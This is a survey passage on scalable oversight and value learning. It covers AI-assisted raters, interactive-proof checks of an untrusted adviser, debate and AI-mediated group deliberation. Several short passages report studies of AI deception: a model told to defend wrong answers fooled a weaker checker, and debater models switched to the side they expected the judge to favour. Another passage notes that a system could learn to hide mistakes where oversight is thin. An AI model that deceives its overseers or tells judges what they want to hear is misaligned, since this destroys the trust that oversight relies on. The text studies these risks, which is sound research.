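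Combining the answers also takes value judgments. Suppose one design saves 10,000 commuters six minutes a day, or 1,000 hours, and the other saves 1,000 people without cars 40 minutes a day, or about 667 hours. The second design is better only if an hour saved for someone without a car counts more than 1.5 times as much. More facts about traffic won't settle how much that hour should count. Christiano and colleagues hope the system will learn such judgments from how people combine answers, but it would learn their biases in the same way.

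In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help a person evaluate work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of training a system to write a fantasy novel. Reading and rating whole novels would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters and prose. Developers train these assistants with ordinary human feedback, because each task is easier than writing a novel. The novel-writing system can then help people evaluate harder work.

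This method relies on work being easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike and colleagues point out that the answer to a yes-or-no question may be no easier to evaluate than to produce, unless the system also has to explain it. The assistants must also cover every aspect of the work that matters, since training can push a neglected aspect in any direction. If none of them checks originality, a novel copied from a published one might score well. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI system list the aspects to assess and another look for omissions.

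Errors may accumulate from one level to the next, as they can over the many steps of a long argument. Training might reduce these errors, for example by having several systems check one another.

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested decomposition with people in its Factored Cognition project. Participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews, but each saw only one step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Judgments of the main claim alone were no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Judging the steps worked better because people could spot some implausible steps in the arguments for false claims. However, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that judgments of individual steps varied widely and that the combined verdict was unreliable.

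These arguments were short. A longer one could hide its flaw among many plausible steps, as the obfuscated arguments that defeated debaters did. Unlike a debater, a copy answering a subquestion has no reason to look for the flaw.

### Giving raters an assistant

An AI assistant can help a rater who lacks knowledge or would overlook a mistake. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. It did better than individual people, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues note in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that people working with it did no better than the model alone. They also note that more thorough critiques tend to include more invented problems.

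Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried to combine people and AI so that together they would judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini better than either could alone. Specially trained fact-checkers supplied the correct answers. The AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it up to 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. When confidence was 62% or lower, they used the majority verdict of crowdworkers instead.

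| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One crowdworker, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of crowdworkers | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with low-confidence cases sent to people | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People judged only 280 sentences under this arrangement. The AI was right on 60.5% of those sentences and the majority vote of unassisted people was right on 71.3%, so sending them to people raised overall accuracy, even though people were less accurate than the AI on the full set.

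The gains may be smaller on new sentences, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same data. Also, if people check only low-confidence cases, they miss the AI's confident mistakes. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences that no person would have checked. A system trained against this arrangement could learn to make exactly this kind of mistake.

The researchers also tested which kinds of help were useful on the 280 difficult sentences. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, warned that the overall score can rise even when the assistant makes people do worse in some cases. The table therefore separates sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right. The figures are averages for individual raters.

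| What raters saw | AI was right | AI was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Those, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Seeing the AI's conclusions helped people most when the AI was right but misled them badly when it was wrong. Seeing only the evidence also helped when the AI was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the search had still turned up useful facts.

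Raters who saw two AI reports arguing for opposite verdicts scored 64.9%, about the same as with no help. They did not rely too much on the AI, but they had to read twice as much text as in the next longest format, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

The sentences date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. Jain and colleagues argue that people will still be needed, partly because they are by definition the better judges of their own preferences. But the same fact makes this method harder to use for values, because developers need correct answers to check whether an AI system's confidence is reliable. The researchers acknowledge that such answers may already be unavailable for moral questions.

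### Making better use of raters

Developers can also get better judgments without giving raters an assistant. UK AISI proposes weighting judgments by confidence, either by giving less weight to choices a rater is unsure about or by giving less weight to raters whose confidence is often misplaced.

A developer could train the reward model to predict a rater's stated confidence instead of treating every choice as certain. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and a 95% preference to 2.94. But if people who say "95%" are right only 70% of the time, the gap should be 0.85. Developers can measure how often raters are right at each confidence level on factual questions. On questions of value, they could check how often people keep the same answer after further thought, although a stable answer may still be biased. Jain and colleagues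 recorded raters' confidence but did not use it in their analysis, so their study does not show whether weighting answers by confidence would have helped.

Spending more time on each rating means collecting fewer ratings. Suppose a developer can pay for eleven one-minute ratings or one eleven-minute rating. If quick raters are independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right 75% of the time, so the slower rating is worth buying only if it is right more often than that. More time is most valuable on questions where first impressions mislead most people, because extra quick ratings don't help there, provided that thinking longer corrects the impression. Waiting to see an answer's consequences, as in the shopping experiment, can help where more thought doesn't.

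Practice seems to have helped Jain and colleagues' raters more than money did. The raters' average individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the third. The researchers attribute this rise to practice, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. Offering a bonus of an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy made no clear difference on the difficult sentences, and raters who saw the AI's verdicts still relied on them too much.

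By the third round, showing people the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full report with its confidence lowered it. Some of the earlier rise to 91.3% may also have come from practice, because people from previous rounds could take part again. Developers who select or train better raters would have to retest whether an assistant still helps those raters.

### Correcting for known mistakes

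If people make predictable mistakes, a system might learn what they want by correcting for those mistakes. Irving and Askell mention research that does this for poor planning and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to be especially impatient when a reward is available immediately.

A common formula divides a reward by 1 + k × delay, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day. Someone offered $50 today or $80 tomorrow values them at 50 and 80/2 = 40, and takes the $50. If the choice is between $50 in ten days and $80 in eleven, the values are 50/11 ≈ 4.5 and 80/12 ≈ 6.7, so they prefer the $80.

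A system that assumed people discount by the same percentage each day could not explain both choices. Taking $50 today implies that a day's wait reduces a reward to less than 62.5% of its value (50/80), but choosing the $80 later implies that a day's wait leaves more than 62.5%. The hyperbolic formula fits both choices, and a system that used it could treat taking the $50 today as a lapse and help the person wait.

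But that person may need the $50 for rent due today. The formula predicts the choice equally well whether it was a mistake or not. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that this problem is general, and that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes. Two explanations fit someone who always orders cake instead of fruit:

- They prefer cake and always choose what they prefer.
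- They prefer fruit and always choose what they like less.

Choosing the option with the highest score r is the same as choosing the one with the lowest −r, so both explanations predict the same orders on every menu, and more observations can't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that favouring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Both explanations are simpler than the truth about most people, who choose well in some situations and badly in others.

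Christiano and colleagues raise a similar difficulty as a reason to prefer iterated amplification. Nobody can observe people's true preferences, so there is no way to check a model of how far people's choices depart from them. Amplification avoids the need for such a model, but it requires trusting the judgments people make when they combine answers.

The usual reply is that modest assumptions are enough to make progress. If we assume that people usually choose what they prefer, we can reject the second explanation of the cake. If we also assume that plans made calmly in advance reflect people's preferences better than last-minute choices, we can conclude that the person really wants the $80. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions help, but argue that they have to come from us rather than from the data. The assumption about calm plans is a value judgment, and it gives the wrong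 answer for the person who has to pay rent. The assumption that people usually choose what they prefer also fails when most people are biased in the same direction.

### Testing one adviser's claims

A person consulting a single AI adviser has no opponent to expose the adviser's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues analyse the conversation as an interactive proof, in which a weak checker questions a powerful party it doesn't trust. The person judges a claim by a series of checks, not by how convincing the adviser sounds. They reject the claim if any check fails and accept it once enough have passed.

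The guarantees depend on three numbers for each check:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that the person does it correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest adviser supplies what the check needs.

If these are the same for all n checks, the two error bounds are

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ

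chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (a × c)ⁿ

With more checks, false claims are less likely to get through, but so are true ones, because the adviser or the person has more chances to make a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the product of two large tables of numbers. A quick randomised test catches a wrong product at least half the time, so q is 0.5. They assume that a is 0.99, and their model of human effort makes c about 0.99. Five tests then limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3% and accept a correct one at least 91% of the time. Redoing the whole multiplication would be a perfect test if people never made mistakes, but under the model they have a 6.2% chance of making one, and could then accept a wrong product. The advantage of small tests depends on these assumptions: if the full multiplication were half as mentally demanding as assumed, it would also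 meet the researchers' targets of accepting a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time.

The first bound holds even if the adviser lies and adapts to the questions, provided that q holds whatever the adviser says and c holds even when the adviser words its answers to confuse the person. An average success rate from an experiment would not establish either condition. The second bound also requires an honest adviser that reliably gives usable answers.

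Random checks can also be too weak to be practical. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once, and the person checks one at random each time. A schedule that breaks one requirement fails a correctly done check only 1% of the time. If the person does 90% of checks correctly, the schedule has to pass 332 checks, more than three times the number of requirements, to keep the chance of wrongly accepting it below 5%.

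Far fewer checks are enough if a false claim must contain many errors. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider tasks that depend on many human judgments, such as whether each passage of a contract is acceptable. They require the overall answer to stay the same when a small share of those judgments changes, say 10%. An adviser defending a wrong answer must then misreport more than 10% of the judgments, so 29 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding a false report, however many judgments there are. Mathematical proofs cover the steps that need no human judgment.

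No such method can work for every task. If the answer depends on every judgment being right, the person has to check them all. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes anyway, so an answer that a few mistakes could overturn isn't very meaningful. They suggest making tasks less fragile by rewording questions or taking a majority vote, but neither removes a bias that everyone shares.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce the amount of human judgment needed by returning the adviser to a saved state before each question, much as cross-examination does in debate. The adviser then can't adjust an answer to fit the previous questions, unless it keeps notes where the reset doesn't reach. In a test that used a digit classifier in place of human judgment, the checker needed about 76 of the classifier's answers, even for a calculation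 that used 67 million. Unlike debate, the method does not need one of two AI systems to be honest.

None of this work has tested whether people can carry out the checks reliably. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another without using the prescribed checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was instructed to defend 198 wrong answers to science questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of them. Haiku accepted 18 when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model. On a harder exam, where Sonnet was not instructed to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged but only 25% of its right ones.

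Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences and contested judgments from their guarantees because these have no agreed truth to check against. Chen and colleagues include human judgments but treat them as correct by definition. A person could use either method to confirm that an adviser had accurately reported what a community's members think a trustee should return. If the members disagreed, neither method would show whose answer to follow.

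## Can debate or group discussion settle questions of value?

Researchers have tested debate almost entirely on questions with known answers, such as who committed a crime in a story or whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. Developers also want to learn what people value, where there are no known answers to check against. Debate can still help, because most questions of value depend partly on facts that people can check. It is much less clear how debate affects the disagreement that remains after everyone accepts the facts.

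### Taking a value question apart

Askell gives the example of a choice between two bicycles. The red one is easier to ride on the local hills, and the blue one costs $100 less. Suppose the red bike also costs $40 more a year to service, which the buyer hadn't considered. The buyer expects to keep the bike for five years and ride over the hills 200 times a year.

| Part of the question | Example | What debate can do |
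|---|---|---|
| Disputed fact | Do the red bike's gears make the hills easier? | Test it: a debater can cite the gear ratios or suggest a test ride |
| Overlooked consequence | The red bike costs $40 more a year to service | Raise it, then check it against a repair shop's prices |
| Remaining preference | Are easier hills worth $300 over five years ($100 + 5 × $40)? | Bring it into view, but not prove either answer right |

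Debaters can still influence the last answer by how they describe the choice. An extra $300 over 1,000 rides is 30 cents a ride, which sounds like much less. Both figures are true, so the red bike's supporter would mention the 30 cents and the opponent the $300. Hearing both is better than hearing one, but if the buyer's answer depends on which figure came last, the debate has not found a settled preference.

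Some claims don't fit neatly into one row. "You'll soon hate pushing the blue bike uphill" is a prediction about the buyer's feelings that will turn out true or false, but nobody can check it during the debate.

### Irving's account

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving says he expects a good debate about "What should we do?" to cover why actions are good, and so to bring in ethics and strategy as well as facts.

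He accepts that an experiment on such debates needs some source of truth, and suggests two. Researchers can use a case where they are confident about one aspect of the answer, as in the proposed résumé debate, where the applicant's name should make no difference. Or they can find two experts who agree on an answer and toss a coin to decide which one must argue against it.

Both tests rely on existing agreement. If debate passed them, we would know that it can stop a skilled opponent from overturning a widely shared judgment, but not how it handles questions on which informed people disagree. Two experts who agree may also both be wrong.

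For those harder questions, Irving would let a debater win by admitting ignorance. He doesn't trust reflective equilibrium if developers apply it incautiously. For example, he would reject the conclusion that humanity's present values are so good that we should lock them in.

He also raises a problem about groups: should people reflect separately and then vote, or vote on each part of a debate as it goes along? Voting on the parts can produce a contradiction even when every voter is consistent. Suppose three people consider closing a bridge:

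| | Is the bridge unsafe? | Should the town close unsafe bridges, whatever the cost to local shops? | Should it close this one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the two reasons for closing the bridge, but a majority also votes to keep it open. Ben and Cara oppose closure for different reasons, and debate can do more to address Cara's objection because Ben already accepts the facts. If an engineer's report convinces Cara that the bridge is unsafe, she will support closing it and the contradiction will disappear.

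Irving thinks letting people reflect first is also dangerous, because the result could be disastrous if the wrong person's reflection counted. He expects the answer to be some mixture of the two approaches but does not know what it would look like.

### Debates between AI systems on moral questions

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested debate on questions without an answer key. They collected 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas but also some matters of opinion, such as whether advanced AI threatens humanity. They asked four AI models each question several times and in different wordings. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, and treated each model's answer as its belief.

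The models then debated in pairs, with three turns each of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, acted as judge. Before some debates, the researchers gave a debater a description of the judge that suggested the judge would disagree with the debater's belief, then let the debater choose a side. For example, a model that favoured doing one's duty over retribution might be told that the judge was vindictive. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to like, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

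This is a problem for the original form of debate, in which debaters choose their own answers. If both choose the answer the judge already believes, nobody argues for the other side.

Models were more persuasive when they argued for their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. On a question of value, though, it could also mean that debate favours whatever the models believe. If both debaters are copies of one system, the side that matches its views would have an advantage unrelated to the judge's values.

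The judge may not have been very open to persuasion. When different models debated the same question, it chose the same side about 85% of the time. The researchers suspect that its prior beliefs played a large part, though some positions may have been easier to defend. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge also favoured whoever spoke second in nearly every pairing of models.

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested the effect of speaking order on a larger set of questions. Three models debated 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models spoke simultaneously in some debates and took turns in others, covering every possible order. The format affected whom they blamed, as the title indicates.

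Neither study shows how debate affects people's values. Carro and colleagues used no human judges, and their 2026 experiments with people covered only factual claims. No experiment yet seems to have had people judge AI debates on contested moral questions.

### Statements a group can accept

There is more human evidence on group discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Over 5,700 people in the UK took part in the experiments, usually in groups of five. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

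1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predictions to select the best few.
4. The group ranks these, and each person criticises the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements, and the group ranks them again.

The researchers compared the system with human mediators, who were participants given some training and promised a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants chose the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, which influenced people's ratings, but they still had stronger endorsement when the researchers adjusted for length.

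Groups also became less divided. The researchers subtracted the percentage of members on one side from the percentage on the other, so a 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. The average rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator wrote the winning statement, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from AI.

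The system gave minorities some protection. They made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements. That weight rose to 36% after the critiques. Still, people moved towards the majority's view more often than towards the minority's.

How much weight a minority should get is itself a question of value. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that designers could change the voting rule to amplify minority voices. An earlier version of the system could choose statements by considering only the person who disagreed most. Such a rule is open to anyone's inspection and easier to examine than a preference implicit in a reward model, but someone still has to choose it.

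Critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that seeking consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in a discussion, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a lasting disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. Such a statement would be useful to an AI system that has to serve all of them. But Tessler and colleagues' system does not check facts, so a group can also agree on a statement that rests on a mistake.

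Reading, writing and returning to a discussion takes time, which limits how many people can take part. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but people who don't take part in a discussion have no chance to reconsider their views.

### Asking which value is wiser

The Habermas Machine starts from people's opinions on a policy. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to find the values behind such opinions. They recruited 500 people, representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions a user might ask an AI system, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

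A chatbot interviewed each participant about how the AI should respond. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked what they had paid attention to in meaningful choices of their own. It then summarised their answers on a "values card". One participant wanted to encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. Another wanted to help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. An AI system could do both in the same reply, whereas "pro-choice" and "follow the religious leader" conflict.

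To connect the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. When most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values using PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, so a value ranks higher if people consider it wiser than other highly ranked values.

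The process typically took 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89% of participants thought their own value had been placed fairly in the graph, even if others had judged another value wiser. The graph contained only one small cycle, so people's judgments were mostly consistent with one another.

Some of this agreement may come from changing the question. A person who believes abortion is murder may be making a serious moral claim, and a card about how to support the girl leaves that claim out. Participants who started with slogans were just as likely as others to say their cards expressed what they cared about, which weakens this worry but doesn't remove it.

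The stories are a bigger weakness. Klingefjord and colleagues designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by giving half the participants a story in which the same person moves in the opposite direction. If most people in both halves said the person had become wiser, the arrow would reflect the storytelling rather than the values.

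### Public input into developers' rules

Developers have also asked the public directly. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic used Pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on one another's, to find principles with broad support across different groups. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise the results as vague, citing statements such as "The AI should always do the right thing", which people can support while disagreeing about what is right. They ran similar exercises themselves, and participants rated the moral-graph process higher on every relevant question, though Klingefjord and colleagues had also invented that process.

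OpenAI started from rules it had already written, its Model Spec. It ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, mentioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, and then surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide for *Collective alignment* (2025). Those surveyed largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted changes based on the disagreements. It says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in this kind of public feedback.

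People who object to a rule in a survey may dislike its aim, or they may be mistaken about its consequences, and these objections call for different responses. A debate before the vote could help separate them, as it could separate Cara's reason for keeping the bridge open from Ben's. The company still decides which objections lead to changes.

### Persuasion or discovery?

The main objection to all these methods is that they may change people's values instead of revealing them. Suppose someone prefers the blue bike, hears a debate and then chooses the red one. We can't tell from that choice whether the debate reminded them how much they dislike hills or a skilled debater talked them into caring about hills temporarily.

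Discussion can change people's views without distorting them. People's values develop as they meet new situations, and Klingefjord and colleagues argue that averaging today's opinions would cut off this learning. Developers therefore need ways to tell a change that people have good reason to accept from one that depends on who was talking. Researchers could measure at least three things to help distinguish them.

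**Stability over time.** Researchers could ask people the same questions a month later, without repeating the arguments. None of the group studies above reports doing this. Tessler and colleagues measured opinions immediately before and after their sessions, so the eight-point gain might have faded within days. An answer that people abandon within a week is a poor target for training, though a lasting answer could still result from effective propaganda.

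**Agreement from opposite starting points.** If people who begin on opposite sides reach the same answer, that answer depends less on where they started. In related work on factual claims, Rahman and colleagues found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after consulting a single adviser, even when they held strong beliefs beforehand.

The best evidence on policy questions comes from a virtual citizens' assembly that Tessler and colleagues held with 200 people representative of the UK. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five, opinion tended to move in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, but opinion on Brexit did not move.

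One mediator wrote for all these groups, so a slant in its statements could also have moved them all in the same direction. The researchers checked whether groups shifted more when the statements leaned towards one side, and found no clear relationship. That is reassuring, but they did not check which reasons the statements left out. Using several mediators with different known slants would be a stronger test.

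Researchers could also vary which side speaks first. Suppose 70% of people support a new library when they hear the case for it first, but only 40% do when they hear the case against it first. Then the order changed the answer for at least 30% of people.

**Endorsement on reflection.** Researchers could show people how a discussion changed their answers and ask whether they stand by the change. The existing evidence is indirect. In Tessler and colleagues' main experiments, participants said in about two thirds of rounds that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. Most participants in the moral-graph study also accepted where their values had ended up. But both groups answered as part of the process that might have swayed them. A tougher test would be to ask people again after showing them the best arguments they had not heard and telling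 them which tactics the debaters had used.

Researchers could add all three measures to human-judged debates about values, because none of them requires knowing the right answer in advance. However, they don't prove that an answer is right, and a skilled persuader might pass any one of them.
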